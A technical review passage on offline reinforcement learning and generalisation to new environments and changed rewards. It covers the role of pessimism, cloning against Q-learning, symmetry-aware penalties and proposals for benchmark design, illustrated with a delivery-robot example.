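These results are consistent with cloning's success in Procgen. Most expert recordings there show a complete solution to a level, so the policy mainly has to recognise what to do in a new layout, whereas no recording in the mazes shows the whole route. Ghugare and colleagues compared only supervised methods in their experiments, so the expected advantage of Q-learning on these datasets is based on their theoretical argument.

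The maze datasets in D4RL were supposed to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues also found that most of the start-goal pairs used for testing already appear together in the training data. This raises doubts about older evidence from these datasets.

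## Whether pessimism explains the weak results

A common explanation for the weak results of offline methods in new situations is that the methods are too cautious. According to this explanation, the policy has learned to avoid behaviour that is missing from the data, including behaviour that the new situation requires.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form of this caution as a penalty on each estimated value:

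$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s')\big] - \Gamma(s,a)$$

The hats mark estimates from the data, and $\Gamma$ is the uncertainty of the estimate, which is small for actions with many recordings and large for the rest.

Such caution can lose more reward when the reward function changes. Suppose the delivery robot has no recordings of the service lift, which is equally likely to be quick, making a trip worth 8, or out of order, making an attempt worth 2. Under the old reward, the main lift is worth 7.29 per trip. Over ten trips, a robot that tries the service lift once and keeps using it if it works averages 73.8 in total, against 72.9 for one that always takes the main lift. After the owner adds the 4-point charge for the main lift, the best recorded route is the stairs, worth 5.31 per trip. The robot that tries the service lift then averages 64.9, against 53.1 for one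 that always takes the stairs, so the average loss from never trying the service lift rises from 0.9 points to 11.8.

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) makes this argument in general form. A dataset is compatible with many possible environments, and the policy with the best average return over them usually has to adapt as it acts. A pessimistic policy without memory can do arbitrarily worse. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that offline training should treat actions missing from the data as uncertain rather than bad, particularly if the dynamics, rewards or task may change after data collection. It accepts that some pessimism may still be necessary to prevent overestimation.

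However, this argument applies to agents that can learn after deployment. In a zero-shot test with a single trip, trying the service lift is worth 5 on average, so the cautious robot is right to take the stairs.

Pessimism also explains the Procgen results poorly. Behavioural cloning only copies recorded actions, so it is at least as cautious as CQL or IQL, yet it gave Mediratta and colleagues their best average results on unseen levels.

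### Mistakes in unfamiliar states

Pessimism is meant to deal with unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, trace much of the shortfall to unfamiliar states instead. They consider three possible sources of failure in an offline method: its value estimates, policy extraction (the step that turns those values into a policy), and the policy's behaviour in states outside the data.

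One study compared value learning with policy extraction by varying the amount of data for each separately, in 15,488 runs across eight environments. The extraction method often mattered more. On a running task with a two-legged walker, weighted cloning scored 99 using IQL's values. A method that moves its actions towards higher values, but penalises departures from the recorded actions, scored 191 using the same kind of values. This second method matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. Value learning mattered more in a large maze with sparse rewards, where every policy based on a simpler value method scored 0.

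Weighted cloning makes poor use of the values because it can only favour some recorded actions over others. Its weights also grow exponentially, so a few transitions can dominate training. For example, a transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$.

To study how a policy behaves in unfamiliar states, Park, Frans and colleagues trained IQL offline on six tasks and then let it continue learning online. Throughout, they measured the policy's error, defined as the squared distance between its actions and those of a near-optimal expert, in three sets of states: the training data, held-out recordings, and the states the policy itself reached. In many of the tasks, online training reduced the error in the policy's own states but left the other two errors flat. The error in the policy's own states was also the best predictor of performance.

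They conclude that offline methods may already choose actions about as well as they can in the states the data cover. But an error that stays flat may still be large, and distance from an expert's actions is misleading where several different actions are equally good.

A smaller experiment found a difference in performance that pessimism can't explain, because the method used no value function. The researchers cloned a policy for reaching goals in a maze, once with ordinary coordinates as input and once with a reversible transformation of them. The two inputs contained the same information, and the two policies had nearly identical errors on training data and held-out recordings. But the policy with transformed coordinates made smaller errors in the states it reached and performed much better.

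One remedy is to collect data with wider coverage. When Park, Frans and colleagues added random noise to an expert's actions during recording, the resulting policies generally improved, although the recorded actions were worse. Another remedy corrects each action at test time by moving it in the direction that most increases the learned Q-value:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

A third remedy keeps the value function fixed and continues to train the policy on the states it reaches. Both test-time remedies improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks tested.

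None of these experiments changed the reward function between training and test, although some tasks had many goals. A new reward would probably make the problem worse, because the agent would tend to visit states that are rare in the recorded behaviour. It would also make the test-time remedies less effective, since they rely on a Q-function that improves actions for the old task. A forward-backward agent could instead use $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$, with the $z$ for the new reward, but that estimate would have to be reliable outside the data.

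### Merging recordings from different contexts

A policy can also fail in new contexts because its training data don't distinguish between the old ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if recordings from many contexts carry no context labels, they look exactly like recordings from one average environment. For each action, the average gives more weight to contexts in which the recorded agent took that action more often. An ordinary offline method then learns the best policy for this average environment, which may not match any actual context.

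Their example has two equally likely contexts, one state and three actions, and the contexts differ only in reward. In terms of the delivery robot, the contexts could be an early and a late shift:

| Route | Early shift | Late shift | True average | Average in the merged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 | −1, not recorded | 0 | 1 |
| Stairs | 0, rarely recorded | 1, not recorded | 0.5 | 0 |
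| Ramp | −1, not recorded | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recorded agent knew the shift and avoided the bad routes, so the merged data contain no rewards of −1. The lift and the ramp therefore both look perfect, but a policy that chooses between them averages 0, while always taking the stairs would average 0.5. A penalty on rare actions doesn't help, because the lift and the ramp both appear often in the data.

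Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why cloning beat methods such as CQL on new levels, since cloning doesn't depend on an average reward. But their example gives cloning little advantage. If the stairs make up a tenth of the early-shift recordings, a cloned policy takes them on 5% of trips and averages 0.025. The proof also requires states that look the same in different contexts, whereas a Procgen screen usually shows much of the level.

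They propose two methods that keep the recordings from each context separate. Pessimistic empirical risk minimisation (PERM) estimates a candidate policy's value in each context with the penalty $\Gamma$, and picks the policy with the highest average over contexts. PERM needs a separate model for every context. Pessimistic proximal policy optimisation (PPPO) takes the contexts one at a time, evaluates the current policy pessimistically in each, and makes the better actions somewhat more likely before moving to the next. At the end, it returns a random one of the policies produced along the way.

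Let $\pi^*$ be the single policy with the best average return over all contexts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, PERM's average return falls short of that policy's by at most

$$7\sqrt{\frac{2\log(6N/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{i,\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_i(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of training contexts, $h$ counts the steps of an episode, and $N$ is the number of policies needed to approximate all those allowed. The square root is the error from having seen only some contexts, and halving it takes four times as many. The sum is the average penalty along the path that $\pi^*$ would take in each training context, so it is small only if every context's recordings cover that path. More contexts don't make up for missing actions.

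PPPO has a similar bound. In the special case where rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, it takes about 55,000 contexts to guarantee a loss of at most 1 point on a ten-step task with four actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The guarantee also requires enough varied recordings from each context, and it holds with probability 2/3. Real problems may need far fewer contexts, but the bound can't explain results from 200 levels.

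Context labels alone wouldn't solve the example of the two shifts. Since nobody recorded the stairs in the late shift, PERM would penalise them there and again choose the lift or the ramp. The recordings must also show what the stairs are worth in both shifts. Still, pessimism helps make the guarantee possible, and Wang and colleagues state that it can help rather than hinder generalisation in their framework.

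These theorems allow contexts to differ in reward, but they guarantee little when the rewards conflict. In the five-cell corridor with a hidden goal, the best single policy averages 0.45, and a method that matches it has no regret by this standard, although a policy that knew the goal would average 0.9. Including the goal in the state would remove the conflict. But if PERM can choose any policy, the number of contexts it needs grows with the number of states, and so with the number of goals. The bound would then require more training contexts than there are goals, so no goal would be new at test time. To cover unseen goals, PERM has to be restricted to policies that behave similarly for similar goals.

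A deliberate change of task can also break the assumption that training and test contexts are independent draws from the same distribution. If every owner in the training data wanted fast deliveries, the theorems don't cover an owner who wants quiet ones.

### Pessimism that respects a symmetry

Weltevrede and colleagues argue that the pattern of the pessimism matters more than its amount. Their example is a robot arm with a shoulder joint and an elbow joint. The shoulder sits on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. The four training contexts place the shoulder at points 90° apart, and the test contexts place it at any angle.

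Rotating the whole arm about the centre doesn't change which forces on the joints are best. A symmetry here is a change to the state that leaves every optimal Q-value unchanged. Pessimism is symmetric if it lowers the values by the same amounts in every rotated copy of a state. If the data cover some shoulder positions better than others, an offline method's pessimism will generally be asymmetric.

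Their main theorem concerns an infinitely wide neural network trained to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. The values must be symmetric across the training contexts, and choosing the action with the highest value must be optimal there. If the best action's value also exceeds the others by a large enough margin, the network's policy is optimal in the test contexts with high probability, however pessimistic the values are.

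One step in the proof is doubtful. It bounds the magnitude of the pessimistic values by the magnitude of the true ones, but a pessimistic estimate of −100 is lower than a true value of 1 and has 100 times its magnitude. The required margin may therefore grow with the pessimism after all.

A companion theorem shows that a less pessimistic value function can generalise worse than a more pessimistic one. Its example again has starting points on a circle. One action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and two others do nothing, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ their true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 everywhere. Now lower the two useless actions by $\eta$ in this asymmetric pattern:

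| Starting point | Ending the episode | Useless action A | Useless action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | $0.9 - \eta$ | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | $0.9 - \eta$ | $0.9 - \eta$ |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | $0.9 - \eta$ |

Ending the episode still looks best at all four training points. But if A's values are plotted against B's, the four points form the corners of a square, and the network joins them with something close to a circle. Halfway between 0° and 90°, the circle lies outside the square and B gets a value of about $0.9 + 0.21\eta$. Once $\eta$ exceeds roughly 0.5, plus a margin for the network's errors, B looks better than ending the episode, so the agent chooses B forever and earns nothing. The overestimate comes from how the network fills in values between the training points, since none of the training values was too high. Because 0.5 is half the entire reward, the pessimism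 here is mild only compared with the symmetric kind.

Weltevrede and colleagues tested both patterns on the arm with networks of ordinary size. They lowered the values by up to $\eta$ and averaged over 50 training runs. The highest possible return is about 1:

| Pessimism $\eta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, test return | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, test return | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
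| Asymmetric, training return | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Symmetric pessimism of 10 generalises better than asymmetric pessimism of 0.1. The asymmetric result at 10 is less informative, because that policy already fails in training. The top row improves partly because the researchers built the values by lowering only those of suboptimal actions, so more pessimism made the right action stand out more. With a real offline method, the suboptimal actions aren't known in advance, and the method may lower the value of a good action that is missing from the data.

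They also ran complete offline methods on recordings from a single shoulder position. To teach the symmetry, they either added rotated copies to the training data or used a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different outputs on an observation and its rotated copy. The table gives test returns. Half of the mixed data is expert data, and 60% of the actions in the poor data are random.

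| Data | IQL, no rotations | IQL, rotated copies | IQL, consistency loss | CQL, no rotations | CQL, rotated copies | CQL, consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Poor | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The consistency loss helped IQL most when the data were imperfect. IQL learns its policy separately from its value function, and the loss applied to the policy. Using rotations only for the value function made no difference, because the policy still learned only from the original position. CQL picks actions directly from its value function, so the loss had to apply to that function. On mixed and poor data, the loss helped CQL no more than rotated copies did.

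These experiments support the use of known symmetries more than the theory that pessimism explains the weak results. The researchers supplied the correct rotations and didn't vary the amount of pessimism in IQL or CQL. A policy trained at one shoulder position could also fail at others for many reasons besides pessimism.

A changed reward usually breaks the central assumption that the optimal Q-values stay the same. For example, if the target moves away from the centre while the shoulder stays fixed, the arm needs different forces. The assumption still holds if the target is part of the state and rotates with the arm. In the corridor, mirroring both the agent's position and the goal also preserves the task, but it swaps the values of "left" and "right". The main theorem doesn't cover such swaps, but a lemma in its proof does, so it may be possible to extend the theorem. Other reward changes,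 such as from "deliver quickly" to "deliver quietly", don't correspond to any symmetry.

### Tests in which the reward did change

The most direct support for blaming pessimism when rewards change is that weighted imitation beat methods using pessimistic values on the unseen goals that Yang and colleagues tested. But weighted imitation is also cautious, because it stays close to the recorded actions, so the comparison is between two cautious approaches. The result also fits poorly with the finding of Park, Frans and colleagues that weighted imitation is usually a poor way to extract a policy, which suggests that rankings of methods on familiar tasks may not hold for new goals.

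Evidence from zero-shot reinforcement learning suggests that pessimism helps when data are scarce, because the conservative penalty improved the forward-backward method most on small datasets. On broad exploratory data, however, plain TD3 usually beat the more cautious methods. Pessimism therefore seems to hurt mainly when the data cover what the new reward requires, and a designer can then reduce it at little risk. Without that coverage, removing pessimism only replaces low value estimates with unreliable ones.

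## Why offline studies of generalisation are few, and how to design the missing ones

Kirk and colleagues argued in their 2023 survey that changed rewards were underexplored, and their counts supported this. Of the 55 environments they listed for testing generalisation, 42 varied the states, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. These numbers overlap because 34 environments varied more than one of these. Ten varied only the observations, nine only the states, one only the dynamics and none only the reward.

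If the layout changes whenever the goal does, a policy's failure may come from either change. A researcher can separate the two by holding the layout fixed, but this is harder in the 21 environments that generate at least part of each level from a random seed.

The survey's tables of methods are even more lopsided, listing only eight methods that researchers had evaluated specifically on changed rewards. Five of those adapt to the new task from experience at test time.

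Kirk and colleagues noted that the standard offline datasets did not measure generalisation to new contexts. They suggested training on recordings from 200 Procgen levels and testing on the full distribution of levels. Mediratta and colleagues later ran almost exactly that experiment.

### What has changed by 2026

Offline studies of generalisation are no longer few for rewards that change within one environment. Zero-shot reinforcement learning studies now routinely test this, and most of the tests are offline. The ExORL tasks that Jajoo and colleagues list are typical, with four rewards for each of four simulated bodies.

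The survey's count of zero probably depends partly on definitions. The survey includes several variants of the DeepMind Control Suite, the simulator behind ExORL, and lists some as varying only the observations. The suite already had several tasks for the same body, but researchers treated these as separate problems rather than as contexts of one problem.

Offline tests on new levels also exist now, though there are fewer of them. The combination of a new reward and a new environment is still largely missing:

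| | Familiar environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar reward** | Ordinary offline benchmarks | Offline Procgen, teams of agents |
| **New reward** | ExORL, goal-reaching in mazes, WebShop | Very few tests |

A delivery company that sent a robot to a new building whose owner had different priorities would need the robot's offline-trained policy to generalise to both a new environment and a changed reward function. Ni and colleagues observed in 2026 that much of the progress in offline learning still comes from benchmarks with fixed environment conditions.

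### Why so few tests change both

Offline studies are few partly because of the available data. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) pairs each dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for evaluation. Some of the recordings would suit a study of new rewards well. In the simple maze tasks, for example, a planner sent the agent to a series of random locations. But the learner trains on rewards for a single fixed goal and is tested on that same goal.

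RL Unplugged, the other standard collection, is similar. It includes the 46 Atari games and 9 control tasks used in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). *Replay across Experiments* (2023) describes three of RL Unplugged's harder datasets, whose tasks are making a humanoid run forwards, inserting a peg into a hole with an arm, and doing the same with a ball. Each dataset was recorded from an agent learning that same task. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that all of RL Unplugged's data come from agents trained online, which it calls a fundamental issue, and that only one of the collection's suites covers environments that change over time.

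Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) point out in *OGBench* that researchers often trained a policy to reach any goal but scored it only on the original goal of a D4RL maze. Their benchmark has 85 datasets and tests each policy on five goals. It also offers 410 single-task versions, each with one fixed goal and the whole dataset relabelled with the reward for reaching it.

Those single-task versions have become popular in their own right. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (May 2026), Chung, Lee and Oh reported results on 100 OGBench tasks, with five goals in each of 20 environments. They trained a separate policy for each task, which is a reasonable way to test their method, which learns to predict states many steps ahead. But each policy deals with only one reward, even though the 100 tasks together look like a wide range.

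Reward families are also hard to design. Kirk and colleagues note that redrawing or rearranging objects is usually easy, whereas a new reward must also be specified to the policy, so that a single policy can be optimal under all the rewards (the principle of unchanged optimality). Each reward should also be achievable and require different behaviour from the others. Random rewards often meet neither condition, as Bendib and colleagues found with random directions. Handwritten rewards can meet all these conditions, but people write only a few of them, such as ExORL's four per body.

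The two meanings of "zero-shot" probably make the gap harder to notice, because researchers can correctly call their results zero-shot after changing only the level or only the reward.

### New environments for a policy that accepts any reward

Bobrin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) come closest to combining the two. In their formal problem, the agent trains on reward-free recordings from several environments, then has to act well in a new environment under any reward. They use the term "zero-shot RL", although their agent also gets a recording from the test environment, which zero-shot generalisation doesn't allow.

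The best version of their method gives each environment its own vector and draws that environment's task vectors from a cone around it. Besides the four-room grid and the windy ant environment, they compared it with the plain forward-backward method (FB) in two other tests, with similar results:

| Test | FB, training environments | FB, new environments | With separate cones, training | With separate cones, new |
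|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass in random mazes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Robot arm with changed friction | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The friction test requires extrapolation, since training used values from 0.4 to 1.0 and the test used 0.1 to 0.3.

More training environments helped up to about 25, after which further ones added less than 3%. Bobrin and colleagues also prove a bound on regret that shows how variety can help or hurt:

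$$\text{regret} \le \frac{3R}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_k + \Delta\right)$$

Here $R$ is the largest absolute reward. The term $\varepsilon_k$ is the worst error that remains when a model of fixed size fits $k$ environments as well as it can, so it cannot decrease as $k$ increases. The training error $\Delta$ may shrink, because more environments usually bring more data. In theory, separate cones help because the model then has to fit only the environments that share a cone.

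The rewards in these experiments hardly vary. The grid has three test goals, the point mass has one goal per maze, and the ant is rewarded only for walking forwards. So the results show that a policy designed for any reward can cope with new dynamics on a handful of tasks, but not what happens when the reward is also unusual. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of changes in dynamics, and that random exploration may reveal too little in more complex environments.

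*BFM-Zero* (2025) reports a related test on a physical humanoid robot with an extra 4 kg attached to its torso. When told to stand on one leg, the robot lost stability and hit something within 5 seconds. After a search for a better task vector, it balanced for more than 15 seconds. A similar search reduced the tracking error of a leap by about 29% when ground friction had changed. These results show that one family of policies can contain suitable behaviour for changed physics. But the policies were trained online in simulation, and the search required trial runs, so the test was neither offline nor zero-shot.

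### Which rewards to hold out

A study to fill the gap could use the delivery robot, with many buildings and a reward that combines a destination with charges for using certain routes. The test rewards should be of three kinds, following the distinctions that Kirk and colleagues draw for contexts in general:

- **Interpolation:** the lift charge is 3 points, and training included charges of 2 and 4.
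- **New combinations:** training included a charge for the lift or for the stairs, but never both at once.
- **Extrapolation:** the charge lies outside the training range, or applies to something that was always free in training.

Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to increase roughly in that order, with new categories the hardest. But the best behaviour under an unfamiliar reward can be the same as under a reward seen in training. Before any charges, the lift is worth 7.29 and the stairs 5.31. Suppose there is also an outdoor ramp, worth 4 and always free. If the lift charge in training went up to 4 points, a charge of 8 is extrapolation, but the stairs are still the best route, as they were at 4.

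A new combination puts a 4-point charge on both the lift and the stairs. The lift is then worth 3.29 and the stairs 1.31, so the robot should take the ramp. This test is harder, even though both charges are familiar, because neither charge on its own ever made the ramp the best route.

The study should therefore also measure how much new behaviour each test reward requires. Let $\pi_i$ be the best policy for training reward $i$, and $\pi_r$ the best policy for test reward $r$. A simple measure is

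$$N(r) = J_r(\pi_r) - \max_i J_r(\pi_i)$$

which is the regret of the best old policy. It is 0 for the lift charge of 8 and $4 - 3.29 = 0.71$ for the double charge. If $N(r)$ is close to zero for most of the test rewards, a method could do well just by choosing among old behaviours.

Each kind of reward should then appear both in the training buildings and in new ones. Suppose a policy scores 0.9 with familiar rewards in familiar buildings, 0.8 when only the reward is new and 0.7 when only the building is new. If the losses add up, it should score 0.6 when both are new. A score well below 0.6 would mean that each change does more harm when combined with the other, which a study that varies only one of them cannot detect.

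### Recordings with known coverage

All methods should train on the same recordings, made without knowledge of the test rewards. Researchers can then relabel the same transitions with 10 reward functions or with 10,000, so any difference in performance must come from the rewards. This comparison is hard to run with levels. When Mediratta and colleagues increased the number of Procgen levels, the agent that made the recordings changed too.

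Coverage has to be measured separately for each test reward. One way is to train a reference policy for the reward in the simulator and calculate how much of its behaviour the recordings contain:

$$C(r) = \sum_{s,a} d_r(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{n(s,a) \ge k\}$$

Here $d_r(s,a)$ is the share of the reference policy's discounted visits in which it takes action $a$ in state $s$, $n(s,a)$ is the number of recordings of that action in that state, and $k$ is a chosen minimum. If all the recordings in the five-cell corridor go right, $C$ is 1 for a goal at the right-hand end and 0 for a goal at the left-hand end. With continuous states, similar states and actions have to share a count.

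The learner never sees $C(r)$, which the researcher uses to tell two kinds of failure apart. A policy that fails on a reward with high coverage has failed to generalise, whereas at low coverage the data may lack the information needed to succeed. The study needs at least one broad dataset and one narrow one, because rankings of methods often change between them.

Much of the raw material for these studies already exists. *Minari* (2026), a public library of datasets, had 338 datasets with 55 million steps in November 2026. They include 170 from BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions, and 50 from the Meta-World robot-arm tasks. Both sets were recorded from experts, so their coverage is probably narrow, but the scripts that generated them are public, so anyone can record new versions with a different policy. Among simulated environments, Kirk and colleagues found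 only one, CausalWorld, that made it easy to vary states, observations, dynamics and rewards together.

### Baselines, and a test with the wrong description

A good score on a new reward means little without comparisons. Three baselines are essential:

- **Ignore the reward.** This policy trains on the average training reward and receives no description of the current one. If it does nearly as well as the method under test, the rewards were too similar.
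- **Imitate.** The researchers run behavioural cloning once with the reward description as an input and once without it, which shows how much of the score comes from the behaviour in the data.
- **Retrain on the test reward.** An offline algorithm learns the new task from the relabelled recordings, as a reference for what the data allow.

A single retraining algorithm may be a poor reference, as OGBench results show. The table compares Park and colleagues' success rates (%) for policies that accept any goal with Chung and colleagues' rates for policies trained separately on each test goal. The bottom row averages the ten environments that Chung and colleagues treat as standard.

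| Environment | Cloning, any goal | IQL, any goal | IQL, one goal | Chung and colleagues' method, one goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 24 | 34 | 53 | 89 |
| Moving one cube | 6 | 68 | 83 | 92 |
| Moving two cubes | 1 | 40 | 7 | 30 |
| Nine-button puzzle | 2 | 95 | 9 | 99 |
| Average of ten environments | 5 | 39 | 23 | 55 |

With implicit Q-learning (IQL), the general policy does better on average than policies trained for the test goals themselves. This may be because training on many goals helps the network learn, but the two sets of results also come from different papers with separate tuning. Researchers who retrained only with IQL would conclude that their general policies had lost no performance, although a stronger single-goal method does much better. They should therefore retrain with several algorithms and use the best result for each reward as the baseline.

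The study also needs a control in which the researchers shuffle the descriptions among the test rewards but still score each episode with its true reward. In the corridor with two possible goals, a policy that uses the description earns 0.9 when the description is correct and averages 0.45 when it is drawn at random. A policy that always goes right averages 0.45 in both cases. If shuffling doesn't change the score, the policy isn't using the description, even if the score is high.

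This control would be particularly useful in WebShop, where the search results already reflect the instruction before the policy makes its first choice. Shuffling the policy's copy of the instruction while keeping the search query unchanged would show how much the policy itself contributes.

The opposite check is to describe the same task differently, by rewording the instruction or multiplying every reward by 100. The policy should behave as it did before, because the best behaviour has not changed.

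### Scores that allow comparison

Raw returns cannot show how well a policy generalises from one reward to another. Suppose a policy earns 30 under a training reward and 6 under a test reward. The gap of 24 looks like a collapse. But under the training reward, random actions earn 10 and a good reference policy earns 50, while under the test reward they earn 5 and 7. The remedy is to measure how far the policy gets from random to reference performance:

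$$\text{score} = \frac{J - J_{random}}{J_{reference} - J_{random}}$$

The two scores are $(30-10)/(50-10) = 0.5$ and $(6-5)/(7-5) = 0.5$, so the policy does equally well on both tasks by this measure. The raw gap can also be misleadingly small. If the policy earned 30 under both rewards, and random actions also earned 30 under the test reward, the raw gap would be zero even though the policy had learned nothing useful for the test reward.

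Fu and colleagues use the same formula in D4RL, multiplied by 100. The formula suits changed rewards because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the score, and neither does potential-based shaping.

Normalised scores are noisier when the random and reference policies earn similar returns. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.2 in the measured return changes the score by 0.005 when the gap between the two policies' returns is 40, and by 0.1 when it is 2. Studies should therefore exclude rewards for which this gap is very small, using a rule fixed in advance. Scores also depend on the choice of reference. In D4RL, a score of 100 stands for a trained agent in some domains, a hand-designed controller in others and an estimated maximum in the rest. A study of new rewards should report two scores, one relative to the best policy trained online and one relative to the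 best policy retrained offline. Comparing them shows how much of the shortfall comes from the data and how much from the method.

The number of test rewards also matters. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across rewards, the standard error of their average is 0.1 with four rewards and 0.02 with 100. Training with more random seeds doesn't reduce this error, because the test rewards stay the same.

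### Questions that such a study could answer

The most basic question is whether varying the rewards helps generalisation as much as varying the levels. In Procgen and with teams of agents, adding levels or tasks helped more than adding recordings, but experiments on mixing families of rewards have given conflicting results. With relabelled data, researchers could increase the number of rewards and the number of buildings separately. They could also test whether the robot must see every reward in every building. 100 buildings and 100 rewards make 10,000 pairs, and a policy that learned from 500 of them and handled the rest would need far less training.

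It is also unclear whether cloning still performs best. It had the best average results in Procgen and WebShop, but in the OGBench comparison it succeeded 5% of the time and IQL 39%. Cloning did better on some OGBench datasets made of short trips. For example, when a four-legged robot had to dribble a ball in an open arena, cloning succeeded 24% of the time, the highest rate of the six methods, and IQL 2%. Because these benchmarks differ in their recordings, networks and tasks, their results don't show whether the reward causes the difference. In a study with fixed recordings, cloning should do well where the recorded actions already suit the new reward and badly where the reward requires different ones. The measures $N(r)$ and $C(r)$ could be used to test this prediction directly.

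The hardest practical question may be how to choose a model without trying it on the new task. Fu and colleagues reserved some D4RL tasks for tuning and others for the final evaluation, because tuning in the test simulator makes offline methods look better than they would be in real use. Chung and colleagues were less strict. They used the default task of each environment to tune the baselines they ran, so they needed to run policies in the same environments they used for the final scores.

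The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from recordings of other policies. In 2020, Fu and colleagues judged it not yet reliable enough for a benchmark. They cited a 2017 advertising contest in which the estimates were so noisy that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, even with an unusually large dataset.

A study of changed rewards could measure this problem directly by training several versions of each method, choosing one using only the recordings and a set of validation rewards, and comparing its test score with that of the best version available. The difference is the performance lost by choosing without test interaction. Relabelling can supply hundreds of validation rewards with very little extra work, which should make the choice less dependent on chance. It is unknown whether a choice that works for interpolation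 also works for extrapolation, and someone who has only a dataset would need to know that before trusting the chosen policy with a new task.
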